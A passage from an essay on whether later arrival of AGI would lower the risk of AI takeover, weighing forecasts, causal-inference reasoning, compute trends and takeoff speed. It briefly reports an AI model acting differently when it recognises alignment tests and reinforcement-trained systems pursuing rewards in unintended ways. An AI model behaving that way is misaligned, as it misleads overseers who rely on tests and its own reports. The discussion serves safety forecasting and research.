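Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, builds a model around this difference. Before AGI arrives, safety improves at a moderate rate because researchers can study only its forerunners. Once AGI exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom assumes a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fairly fast progress, then several years at roughly the old rate, and very slow progress after that. He has no measurements of these rates. A pause after AGI exists comes too late to count as preparation time, but the same argument applies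 to systems just short of AGI.

Delaying AGI can give people more years to prepare but less time with systems close enough to AGI to be worth studying. Suppose that without a delay, such systems appear at the start of 2028 and AGI follows at the start of 2030. Counting from the start of 2027, people have three years to prepare, including two with such systems. Now suppose governments ban large training runs for ten years from the start of 2027, while chips and algorithms keep improving. When the ban ends, developers combine a decade of improvements at once, reaching a system close to AGI by the middle of 2037 and AGI by the start of 2038. People have eleven years to prepare, but only six months with a system worth studying.

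The dates are invented, but Bostrom lists this kind of backlog among the ways a pause could go wrong. He adds that the world would also have missed the chance to adapt to weaker AI. A ban that took effect in 2029, just below AGI, could lengthen both periods.

In some of his scenarios, the best policy is to reach AGI faster than would otherwise happen and then pause briefly before using it widely. In one, AGI would normally be available in five years, but the best launch date is only 1.3 years away. The years before AGI still reduce the risk in his model, but more people die during a longer wait. The model counts the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day, and assumes that a successful superintelligence would prevent most such deaths. Someone who cared only about avoiding an AI catastrophe would have no reason to hurry.

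### Lifland's three routes

Lifland explained his 2022 forecasts by asking how humanity might succeed. He put the chance of avoiding catastrophe at about 50%, and divided it like this:

- 10 points for worlds where alignment turns out not to be very hard, and common-sense safety work is enough.
- 20 points for worlds where researchers solve it through hard technical work, with little help from governments but probably a lot from weaker AI systems.
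- 20 points for worlds where hard technical work succeeds because governments or developers coordinate to slow down, giving researchers plenty of time with systems that are useful to study but not yet able to cause a catastrophe.

He thought extra time would make little difference if alignment was easy. It would help the technical route most, because the field could grow, but he wasn't sure how much it would help, since a later date might mean less time with strong systems. He settled on a slight benefit for coordination, though he wasn't sure whether extra time would help or hurt. It would probably bring more warning shots, but by then the leading developers might not care about alignment at all and would be harder to bring into an agreement.

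Lifland then translated these views "very roughly" into numbers. His estimated chance of success rises from 40% if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2030 to 55% if it arrives after 2060. If the easy route contributes 10 percentage points at every date, the other two together must grow from 30 points to 45. He didn't say how much of that growth comes from each.

Nearly all his reasons are about what people could do with the time. He didn't argue that AGI must have been easy to build if it came early, or that early arrival makes a fast takeoff more likely. Kokotajlo did think early AGI implied a faster takeoff, and his answers fall much more steeply. Two forecasters are too few to establish a pattern, but we would expect this difference if people who think mainly about lost time give answers that depend less on the date than people who also consider what the date implies about the world.

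Even Lifland's reasoning isn't purely causal. He wrote that longer timelines are "probably associated with more warning shots", and warning shots, as on Kokotajlo's list, can delay AGI as well as result from its late arrival.

### Four ways to get five more years

Whatever delays AGI by five years will usually change other things as well, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the extra time. The table compares four possible causes of delay.

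| Cause of the delay | What it could leave unchanged | What it changes besides the date |
|---|---|---|
| Investors spend less | How hard AGI is to build, and relations between governments | Developers have fewer chips, some leading companies fail, and safety teams may lose funding too |
| Chips are scarce | The supply of new ideas, and the desire to win a race | Some countries lose more computing power than others, and researchers work harder on efficient algorithms |
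| Governments agree to pause | How hard AGI is to build | Governments inspect and cooperate more, some development may go underground, and chips and algorithms may pile up |
| Nobody finds a crucial idea | Spending, chip production and competition, at least at first | Many more chips exist when someone finds the idea, and earlier systems resemble AGI less |

Lower spending and a missing idea could have opposite effects on the computing power available when AGI arrives. Developers with less money would have to rely more on better algorithms, and would have fewer chips on which to run copies of the finished system. If money were plentiful and only an idea were missing, factories would keep making chips for five years, and developers could use them all for AGI as soon as someone had the idea. This compute overhang could make takeoff faster. Lower spending by AI developers might not leave them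 with fewer chips, though, since chipmakers might sell to other customers and leave a large stock for AI developers to buy later.

The effects of a chip shortage also depend on its cause. Ord's Forethought essay considers a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which would deprive the West of its biggest source of chips. That would delay some developers much more than others and leave the two countries that most need to negotiate on far worse terms. Export controls on chips might slow China at first, but Ord thinks that by 2035 they could have helped it get ahead by giving it a reason to build its own chip industry.

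An agreed pause probably changes the most. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommended that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would also force AI companies to be more open and spread power among more companies and countries. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, describes rapid economic change during that decade. The economy would double in size about once a year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans would still have paid jobs. If this world turned out safer than one with superintelligence in 2030, the reason might be the extra ten years, the openness, or the fact that the two governments had managed to agree at all.

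Other plans combine time with politics in the same way. Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) pairs strong international cooperation with ten years for safety work, action by the US government with one to three years, and a single cautious company with a lead of two to nine months. Comparing the ten-year plan with the two-month one therefore can't isolate the effect of time, though the pairing is sensible for planning because more political will usually allows more time.

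An agreed pause could mean several different policies. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord prefers a moratorium, which stays in force until society decides to lift it, to a pause that ends automatically. He mentions a ceiling on capabilities, a limit on how fast they may grow each year, and limits on the computing power that AI can use to do AI research. Over the same number of years, a ceiling just below AGI would give researchers much more advanced systems to work with than a low ceiling would.

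### Does obesity shorten life?

Epidemiologists have argued about a similar problem for almost two decades. Many studies compare the death rates of people with different body mass indexes (BMI, weight divided by the square of height) and conclude that obesity shortens life. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, object that these studies don't specify how anyone's BMI would change. Different methods could lead to different death rates, even if they gave the same people the same BMI.

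*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* (Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce, 2016) illustrates the point with invented numbers. Hernán and Taubman would want a researcher to say that exercise could prevent 100,000 deaths among obese people, diet 50,000, the two together 120,000, and liposuction none, rather than blame obesity for 100,000 deaths a year. Liposuction and exercise may reduce weight by the same amount, but exercise also strengthens the heart.

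A forecaster who says that AGI would be safer in 2035 than in 2030 hasn't said what would cause the delay. If a treaty caused it, the delay may have benefits beyond the later date. A delay caused by a missing idea may change only the date, or may be harmful if the chips that accumulate in the meantime make AGI more dangerous.

Vandenbroucke and colleagues don't accept the objection in full. They reply that exercise isn't a single intervention either, since running, cycling and boxing may affect health differently, and so may a 100-metre and a 200-metre sprint. If a causal question makes sense only once we have specified the intervention completely, we can never ask one. Sometimes the method also hardly matters. Several kinds of drug lower blood pressure in different ways, and they generally bring the expected benefit.

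Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, goes further and defends the original question. The expression do(obesity = x) describes an imaginary operation that changes obesity and nothing else, so its effect doesn't depend on anyone's choice of diet or exercise. The effect of changing obesity through diet is a different quantity, for which Pearl suggests a separate symbol. He uses smoking as a comparison. A law can stop cigarette advertising but can't simply stop people from smoking. Researchers still want to know what smoking does to the lungs, because if it did nothing, no campaign against it could reduce cancer.

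Both sides have a point about AGI. A government choosing a policy needs to know the policy's full effect, including its side effects. Someone asking whether lack of time is dangerous wants Pearl's narrower quantity. But his imaginary operation is harder to picture for AGI's arrival date than for a person's weight, because factories could be making chips during any extra years. To define the effect of five more years alone, a forecaster has to specify how many chips are made in that time.

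The obesity literature also offers a practical test. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity*, a review, quotes a proposal to randomly assign people to treatments that cause weight loss in different ways. If health improves by a similar amount under all of them, the weight loss itself is probably responsible. A survey could similarly ask forecasters how much a five-year delay would change the risk under each of the four causes in the table. Similar answers for all four would suggest that a forecaster thinks the extra time matters more than what caused the delay. If her answers ranged from a large fall in risk to a rise, a question that specified only "five years later" would be too vague for her to answer.

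### Preparation time by itself

The controlled direct effect isolates the effect of preparation time. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) defines it as the change in an outcome when we change one thing and hold everything else that affects the outcome at chosen values.

His standard example is a birth-control pill that may cause blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancy, and pregnancy makes clots more likely, so women who take it could have fewer clots overall even if the drug itself causes them. Comparing women who aren't pregnant, with and without the pill, shows what the drug does directly. (The comparison has to be a fair one in other respects, as in a randomised trial.)

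For AGI, the controlled direct effect of having ten years to prepare instead of five is

CDE(z) = P(C | do(ten years, z)) − P(C | do(five years, z))

where z stands for the facts held fixed. A negative answer means that the extra time makes the world safer. Four groups of facts belong in z:

- how hard AGI is to build, and the method that developers use to build it
- how much computing power they have when it arrives
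- which companies and countries lead, how large their leads are, and whether they are racing at the outset
- how the world stands in other respects that the source of the delay might change, such as war between the leading countries

Research, trained people, institutions, laws and lessons from weaker AI must stay out of z. Extra time makes a difference by changing these things, so if we held them fixed as well, five more years would have no effect. Whether a race is still under way when AGI arrives must also stay out, since a treaty may have ended it by then. The forecaster should also say whether the extra years come before or after systems resemble AGI, because the effects could be very different.

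The answer can depend on the values chosen for z. Suppose a large stock of spare chips makes AI improve so quickly after AGI that researchers have little chance to apply what they know. The risks might then be as follows, with invented numbers.

| | Few spare chips at arrival | Many spare chips at arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Five years to prepare | 40% | 60% |
| Ten years to prepare | 25% | 55% |

The five extra years of preparation cut the risk by 15 points if there are few spare chips and by 5 points if there are many. But if the delay comes from a missing idea and chips pile up in the meantime, the world moves from the top left of the table to the bottom right, and the risk rises from 40% to 55%. A treaty that limited chip production for the same five years would instead lower the risk from 40% to 25%. Someone who saw only the first delay might conclude that preparation is useless, when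 in fact the extra chips raised the risk by more than preparation lowered it.

We can't subtract a controlled direct effect from the total change and attribute the rest to the chips. In this example, the remainder would be 30 points using the left-hand column and 20 using the right. Vansteelandt notes in *Mediation analysis* that in 1992 the epidemiologists Robins and Greenland defined a way to divide a total effect, and that it has no counterpart for controlled direct effects. Their division uses a natural direct effect, which holds the chips at whatever level they would have reached without the delay.

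Pearl shows how much the two kinds of direct effect can differ. He imagines a drug that works only with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when he is on the drug. Without the drug he takes no aspirin, so if we hold his aspirin at that level, the drug does nothing and its natural direct effect is zero. If we give him aspirin regardless, the drug works. Safety research may be like this drug if it helps only when a developer has time to stop and use it. Ten more years of research might then achieve a great deal if the leading developer has a year to spare, but nothing if every developer is only weeks ahead of the next.

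### Does more time lower the risk?

There is very little direct evidence about the effect of preparation time alone. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* said in 2022 that researchers had put a lot of effort into predicting when AI would arrive and apparently much less into how the date affects the risk. The forecasts in Lifland's thread and on Metaculus combine the effect of time with everything else an early date implies. Lifland's account of his three routes comes closer to isolating the effect of time, but it is one person's intuition, and he was unsure about half of it.

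AI governance grew from an unfamiliar phrase into a profession in ten years, so a decade is long enough to train people, but we can't tell from this whether those people have made a catastrophe less likely. The same is true of most other things we can count, including papers, institutes and laws. Some of this work probably helps, because people rarely make a complicated technology safe on the first attempt, but the size of the benefit is a guess.

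Formal models still require the guess, but they show what it depends on. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety work reduces it by the same fraction each year. The table shows what happens if AGI arrives after eight years instead of three.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Risk after three years | Risk after eight years | Gain from the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48.5% | 46.1% | 2.4 points |
| 5% | 42.9% | 33.2% | 9.7 points |
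| 20% | 25.6% | 8.4% | 17.2 points |
| 50% | 6.3% | 0.2% | 6.1 points |

The delay helps most when progress is neither very slow nor very fast. At 1% a year, five more years reduce the danger very little, and at 50% a year researchers have removed most of it before the delay begins. Bostrom finds a similar pattern in his model, where the longest waits are worthwhile at intermediate-to-slow rates of progress. So two people can agree that early AGI would be very dangerous but disagree about whether a delay would help, because one thinks alignment research is making progress and the other doesn't.

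Time can also help people find out how dangerous a system is. In another version of Bostrom's model, developers test a system each time safety work cuts its risk by another 20%, and a system with a 30% risk of catastrophe fails the test 30% of the time. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. They still improve the outcome, because developers can launch sooner when a system keeps passing and wait longer when it keeps failing. Outside the model, this works only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

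One argument against delay is that people would waste the time, either because the useful work can't start until AGI is close or because the methods will have changed by then. This would make the controlled direct effect small, but not harmful. Another argument is that waiting is itself dangerous. Bostrom points out that a pause would expose the world for longer to the misuse of existing AI, and to other threats that more advanced AI might have helped with. Ord worries that years without a dramatic change could discredit the people who warned about AI, leaving them with less influence when that change comes.

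Most of Bostrom's long list, however, is about pauses rather than extra time itself. An exemption for national security could push AI development into the military. A ban could drive it to less scrupulous developers or into secret programmes, and enforcing the ban could require a powerful system of surveillance and control. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people unwilling to accept another one later. These are serious objections to particular policies, but none of them applies to a delay caused by a missing idea. Such a delay would instead create the backlog of chips, which a well-designed treaty might prevent.

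## Easy scaling and the present paradigm

To isolate the effect of preparation time, a forecaster has to hold fixed how hard AGI is to build. She can't do that when answering a question about "AGI by 2030", because the date is evidence about the difficulty. If someone builds AGI in 2029, no more than about three years of work remained at the end of 2026.

Forecasters often measure progress toward AGI in effective compute, which is the computation used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Using ten times as much computation raises effective compute tenfold, and so does finding a method that needs only a tenth as much. In this simple picture, AGI arrives when effective compute reaches the required level. An early arrival means that the remaining gap was small, that effective compute grew quickly, or both.

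### From the date to the difficulty

Suppose that at the end of 2026 the further effective compute needed for AGI is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 orders of magnitude, so the expected requirement is 6, and that effective compute grows tenfold each year. AGI then arrives by the end of 2030 only if the requirement is 4 or less, which has a one-in-three chance. Learning that AGI did arrive by then rules out every requirement above 4 and lowers the expected requirement from 6 to 2.

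Now suppose growth might equally well be two factors a year. Developers would then cover 8 factors in four years, and AGI would have a two-thirds chance of arriving in time. Early arrival is twice as likely with fast growth as with slow growth, so learning of it raises the probability of fast growth from one half to two thirds. The expected requirement given early arrival is 2 if growth was slow and 4 if it was fast. Overall it is

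1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 4 = 3.3

The same news now lowers the expected requirement to 3.3 instead of 2, because faster growth explains part of the early date.

Tom Davidson, a researcher now at Forethought, built a model that estimated how much computation AGI would need by comparison with the human brain. With the settings he chose, it predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated with the new data. The forecast moved about a decade earlier because these inputs were growing faster, even though no one had discovered that AGI needed less computation.

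One factor of ten a year is close to current estimates of the combined growth in computing power and software efficiency. In February 2026, METR, a research group that evaluates advanced AI, published Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Kwa assumes that computing power multiplies by 2.6 a year until 2029 and that software efficiency was multiplying by 5 a year in January 2026. Together these give a factor of 13 a year, or 1.1 factors of ten. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists lower estimates of software progress. Two are about three and four times a year, and in another the computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months. Combined with Kwa's figure for computing power, these give 0.9 to 1 factor of ten a year.

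Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure software progress directly by taking a published model design and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and training small models on different combinations. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years, which is less than a doubling each year. But their models were tiny by current standards, and many improvements only help large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which one technique makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run a hundred thousand times larger 4 times as efficient. Patel and Han's result is therefore probably too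 low for the largest models. Nobody knows even the present growth rate precisely, but a hundredfold a year would be well above any of these estimates.

The reason effective compute grew quickly also matters. If investors spent more, perhaps because of a rivalry between companies or countries, the fast growth is little evidence of how hard AI is to improve. If researchers found better algorithms without extra effort, then good ideas were easy to find. They may still be easy to find after AGI, which could make takeoff faster. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reasons this way about a recent speed-up at one leading company. Someone who doubts that AI assistance caused the speed-up should conclude more firmly that progress had become easier, unless hiring or computing power for experiments also grew faster.

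A late arrival date for AGI is weaker evidence about how hard it is to build than an early one. Nobody can build AGI in 2029 unless it is possible by then, but AGI may fail to appear by 2045 either because it is hard to build or because governments stopped it. Since mid-2026, the AI Futures Project has avoided this ambiguity by forecasting when AI would reach each milestone if development went as fast as technically feasible. The surveys described earlier didn't set this condition, so their late dates cover both possibilities.

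### If growth slows after 2030

Computing power probably can't keep multiplying by 2.6 a year, because developers will run into limits on money, electricity and chip production. Kwa assumes that the yearly multiple falls from 2 in 2030 to 1.25 in 2058. Computing power would then grow by about 3.6 orders of magnitude between 2030 and 2044, compared with 5.8 if it kept multiplying by 2.6 a year. Software progress might also slow if many algorithmic improvements depend on larger training runs.

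If growth in effective compute slows, a late arrival date would exaggerate how hard AGI was to reach. Suppose effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, and by half an order of magnitude a year afterwards. AGI at the end of 2036 would then imply a requirement of 7 orders of magnitude, although ten years at the original rate would have covered 10. Part of the difference between an early and a late world would be that the late one had not reached AGI when rapid growth ended.

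The slowdown is an assumption, and METR's projection of it isn't independent evidence, because Kwa took the figures for the years after 2030 roughly from the AI Futures Project's model. One of that project's forecasters has since noted that its projections date from December 2025 and that he now expects more investment in AI than he did then, so the slowdown could come later or be milder.

### What the same condition tells different people

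How much someone learns from "AGI by 2030" depends on what they expected beforehand. The table uses the earlier example, in which growth is equally likely to be one or two factors of ten a year. The three people in the table disagree only about how large the remaining requirement could be.

| | Expects AGI soon | Unsure | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest requirement she thinks possible | 5 factors | 12 factors | 40 factors |
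| Chance of AGI within four years | 90% | 50% | 15% |
| Expected requirement beforehand | 2.5 | 6 | 20 |
| Expected requirement given AGI within four years | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Chance that growth is fast, given AGI within four years | 56% | 67% | 67% |

Conditioning on early AGI arrival barely changes the first person's beliefs, but the sceptic has to lower their estimate of how hard AGI is to build by nearly 17 factors of ten. This brings their estimates close together. If they still give very different risks for AGI by 2030, they probably disagree about something other than how hard it is to build.

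Real forecasters differ about as widely. In his Forethought essay, Toby Ord reports that Kokotajlo's median is 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord's own median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, and he gives it about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. These dates aren't strictly comparable because the milestones differ, but conditioning on AGI by 2030 excludes about half of Kokotajlo's probability, while a similar condition excludes around four fifths of Ord's.

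Many sceptics think present methods lack something essential that more computation won't supply. Kokotajlo is mostly unimpressed by such claims but finds two of them plausible: that present systems are too poor at learning continually from experience, and that they need far more data than people do. A sceptic who supposes that AGI arrives by 2030 has to suppose either that someone solved these problems quickly or that the problems didn't matter.

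She might also decide to trust the people who had predicted early AGI, many of whom also predict catastrophe. That would be reasonable if the same understanding of AI had led them to both predictions, but people who are right about the date can still be wrong about the danger. Either way, her stated risk could rise steeply for early dates because she had lost confidence in her own judgement. A believer who agreed with her about the effects of lost time and fast takeoff might give nearly the same risk at every date.

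### Dates that were almost impossible

In his 2022 thread, Lifland asked about AGI arriving before 2025, then less than 28 months away. He gave this only a 1% chance, so his 65% risk estimate for AGI arriving in that period added just 0.65 percentage points to his overall 50.45%. An estimate of 0% would have made the total 49.8%, and 100% would have made it 50.8%. His other beliefs therefore placed almost no constraint on that estimate.

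Such an answer is also very sensitive to the few futures that fit the condition. Suppose a forecaster imagines 1,000 futures, with AGI arriving before 2025 in ten of them. In five, somebody finds a simple algorithm that turns existing computers into AGI, and the risk is 90%. In the other five, people apply the word "AGI" to a system much weaker than she had in mind, and the risk is 10%. Her answer is 50%. Nobody can judge unlikely futures to within two in 1,000, yet moving two from the second group to the first raises her answer to 66%, and moving two the other way lowers it to 34%.

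The thread's median risk estimate was 14 points higher for AGI before 2025 than for AGI between 2025 and 2030, while Metaculus gave the same figure for both periods. The thread's higher estimate may reflect a common belief that such a sudden arrival would be especially dangerous, but it is weak evidence that risk keeps rising as the arrival date gets closer to the present.

People who expect AGI soon have the same difficulty with late dates. In December 2025 Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. To imagine AGI arriving that late, he has to suppose that something unusual delayed it, as in his 2022 example of a ban and a North Korean project. Most of the probability he gives to late dates is for these unusual worlds, rather than for the future a sceptic expects when she predicts a late date.

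### What is still unknown at the end of 2026

In 2022, assuming that AGI would arrive by 2030 meant assuming that scaling would keep working for years. It has, so we learn nothing new from that implication today. The best new evidence about what we can still infer from an early date comes from OpenAI, which published its internal measurements of pretraining in November 2026.

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI reports this loss as "log-perplexity". If it uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a value of 0.76 means that the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.1 equally likely tokens. A second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for doing tasks well.

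Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that this number tracks the main source of progress in AI, and he proposes that companies use it to set shared limits on development. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.70, and thinks AI could bring many fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

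OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Reducing loss from 0.76 to the middle of Pachocki's next range would take a little over three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

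A forecaster can read this acceleration in at least two ways. Progress may really have sped up and may stay fast, in which case AGI by 2030 needs less explanation. Or OpenAI may have been catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once to a model called Spud in about March 2026. The company could then train larger models quickly with computing power it already had. The AI Futures Project had mentioned rumours of such a "pretraining overhang" before OpenAI published its figures.

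The catch-up explanation fits the timing and makes the change look much less dramatic. If the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is spread evenly over the years since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, it is 0.04 to 0.05 a year, about twice the rate before February and less than a third of the rate after it. A forecaster who accepts this explanation shouldn't extend the steep line to 2030, but she could still think AGI is close, since the models have improved whatever the reason.

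*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. The blog's author doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens, and it isn't clear that the figures correct for this.

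A bigger problem is that loss misses half of the training process. Pretraining changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, a period of almost three years in which OpenAI's models became far more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two models from that period, GPT-4o and o3. They had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply from Anthropic's chief science officer, shows that the loss of Anthropic's models has fallen over time too, and also stresses that loss leaves out reinforcement learning.

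No one knows what loss AGI would need, either. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked after OpenAI's release that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Models could probably reach Pachocki's next range by about 2030 even at the old rate. A forecaster who supposes that AGI arrives by 2030 therefore learns less about whether someone will build a model that good than about what such a model can do after reinforcement learning.

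Kwa's model has a similar unknown. To go from automating half of AI research tasks to 73% of them, AI may need about 4.5 to 67 times more effective compute. This multiple and the rate at which software improvements get harder to find affect his forecast more than anything else he varied. AGI before 2030 would suggest that the true multiple is near the bottom of the range. Nobody can yet establish from published data whether it is.

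### Will early AGI use present methods?

In the present AI paradigm, large models are pretrained mostly on human writing and then refined by reinforcement learning. If AGI arrives in 2029, it will probably come from these methods, because researchers will have had little time to invent others and make them work at a large scale. Also, if the present methods had lacked something essential, AGI would probably have taken longer.

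Over a longer period the methods can change completely. Ord points out that nine years before he wrote, there were no large language models and no transformer, the design they depend on. Suppose there is an 8% chance each year that a new paradigm replaces the present one. AGI built three years from now would have a 78% chance of using present methods, compared with 22% for AGI built eighteen years from now. The 8% is invented, but at any steady rate of change, the later AGI arrives, the less likely it is to use present methods.

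If AGI arrives early, it will use present methods partly because there was no time to replace them. A delay could change the methods, but not the amount of effective compute that AGI needs. If a government banned large training runs for fifteen years, that requirement would be the same afterwards, but the paradigm might be different, especially if the ban encouraged researchers to look for methods that needed less computation. Whether that would be good depends on whether the new methods were safer.

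### Are models trained on human text safer?

In Forethought's note, MacAskill and Taylor argue that the present paradigm may be unusually safe. Models that learn from human writing come to understand human values in depth, which makes it relatively easy to train them to act on those values reliably. It would be much harder to teach what people care about to a hypothetical AI that learned from scratch to win strategy games such as StarCraft. Since early AGI is more likely to come from the present paradigm, this is a reason to expect a lower risk of AI takeover if AGI arrives early.

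The size of the effect depends on how much safer present methods are. Suppose the risk is 30% with present methods and 50% with whatever replaces them, and that nothing else depends on the date. With the 78% and 22% from the previous example, the risk would be about 34% if AGI arrived in three years and 46% if it arrived in eighteen. If present methods were only 5 points safer, the gap between the two dates would be about 3 points. Nearly all the forecasters in Lifland's thread gave higher risks for early dates, so either they thought the other reasons were much stronger or they didn't consider this one.

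The argument is strongest for a model that has learned mainly by predicting text. But reinforcement learning, which is also how an AI would learn StarCraft, has become more important since 2024, and Kokotajlo expects it to use most of the training computation. An AI that spends most of its training earning rewards for finished tasks may still understand human values but learn to pursue the rewards in ways people wouldn't want. By 2030, "the present paradigm" could therefore mean something less safe than it did when most training was pretraining. OpenAI's recent improvements in pretraining may slow this shift, though its figures don't show how it divides computation between the two stages. A shared limit on pretraining could speed up the shift. Lorica reports that Anthropic has warned that such a limit would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own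 alignment problems.

Current models' good behaviour in tests is becoming less reassuring. A study by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor in METR's *Notes* used AI agents to explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model that recognises an alignment test may behave better in it than in real use, which would make the present paradigm look safer than it is.

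MacAskill and Taylor may still be right that present methods are safer than the likely alternatives. Nobody has a comparably capable general system built without human text, so the comparison can't yet be tested. Such a system might deceive people more often, or in ways that are harder to recognise. But heavier use of reinforcement learning would make present methods more like the StarCraft example. That is a reason to think early arrival has a smaller safety advantage than they suggest, though probably still some.

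Safety faults that the tests missed would be especially damaging if AGI came early. With only a few years left, people would depend heavily on AI to do safety research, as Lifland assumed in the part of his forecast where hard technical work succeeds. If the models did that research badly and nobody noticed, there would be even less time for useful safety work than people thought. A later arrival would give people longer to notice the problem and correct it.

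### The paradigm after AGI

Even if present methods are safer, the world may not keep using them for long after AGI arrives. Kokotajlo thinks much larger versions of current systems could automate all or almost all AI research before they can learn continually or use data as efficiently as people do. They might compensate by learning from all their deployed copies and being updated often. He expects the missing abilities to follow soon after research speeds up, through new paradigms that the AI systems help find.

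MacAskill and Taylor's argument depends on which methods produce the system that could take over. They say superintelligence is especially likely to come from the present paradigm if it comes early. But if Kokotajlo is right, AGI could come from present methods in 2029 and superintelligence from different ones a year later. Suppose that, in the earlier example, automated research has a 60% chance of replacing present methods before AI becomes powerful enough to take over, whichever year AGI arrives. The advantage of the early date then shrinks from 11 percentage points to a little over 4.

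A safe first AGI could still make later systems somewhat safer. If the systems that automate research reliably do what people intend, they can check the methods proposed to replace their own, reject dangerous ones, and explain the problems to the people in charge. If they do poor safety work and nobody notices, people may approve a new paradigm without knowing it was poorly tested.

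## Whether early arrival means a fast takeoff

If AI systems replace present methods within a year of AGI, people will have little time to check the replacements, and a faster takeoff would leave them even less. Kokotajlo listed things that Christiano should expect if he came to expect AI sooner. Faster takeoff was on the list, and it was the item least related to lost time. But some people, including Kokotajlo at times, have argued that takeoff would be faster if AGI arrived late.

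Forecasters also measure takeoff between different milestones. Tom Davidson's 2023 model measures it from when AI could do 20% of the economy's cognitive work until AGI. The AI Futures Project measures it from when AI can do all the coding at a leading company until superintelligence. A takeoff that lasts three years by one definition could be much longer or shorter by the other.

### Cheap improvements

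MacAskill and Taylor gave the simplest argument for a link between early arrival and a fast takeoff. If AI is easy to improve, they argued, it would reach AGI sooner and also advance faster afterward.

An early date is only indirect evidence about how fast progress will be after AGI. Improvements may be easy up to AGI and hard beyond it, perhaps because models learn quickly from human writing until they match the people who wrote it, and there is no superhuman writing to learn from after that. A forecaster who infers a fast takeoff from an early date is assuming that progress will stay easy after AGI.

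The most important question after AGI is whether progress keeps speeding up. Suppose AI systems have taken over all the research at one company and need six months to double the speed of that research. Better AI researchers should double it again sooner, but the remaining ideas may be harder to find. The table shows how much the speed of takeoff depends on which effect is stronger.

| Each doubling takes | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
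|---|---|---|
| 30% less time than the last | 17 months | 19 months |
| The same time as the last | 30 months | 5 years |
| 20% more time than the last | 45 months | 13 years |

Ten doublings make research about a thousand times as fast. In the top row, they take less than two years, and the early doublings take up nearly all of that time.

### Software before chips

AI can improve through better algorithms, better chips or more chips, and in principle AI could speed up all three. Algorithms are the quickest to improve, because an AI system that finds a better training method can try it on machines its developer already owns. A better chip design doesn't help until a factory has made the chips, and new factories take years to build.

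AI will probably also automate software research before most other work. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives several reasons: AI systems have a lot of code to learn from, AI research involves little physical work, few regulations restrict it, and researchers know their own tasks better than other people's. Davidson therefore expects that when AI can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it will be able to do more than 20% of AI research.

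So a fast takeoff could happen soon, using the chips of 2029, before most industries had changed much. MacAskill and Taylor imagined something like this in their 2027 scenario. Software coming first removes a reason to think that early arrival must be slow, but it doesn't by itself make early arrival the faster case, because software would also come first in most worlds where AGI arrives late.

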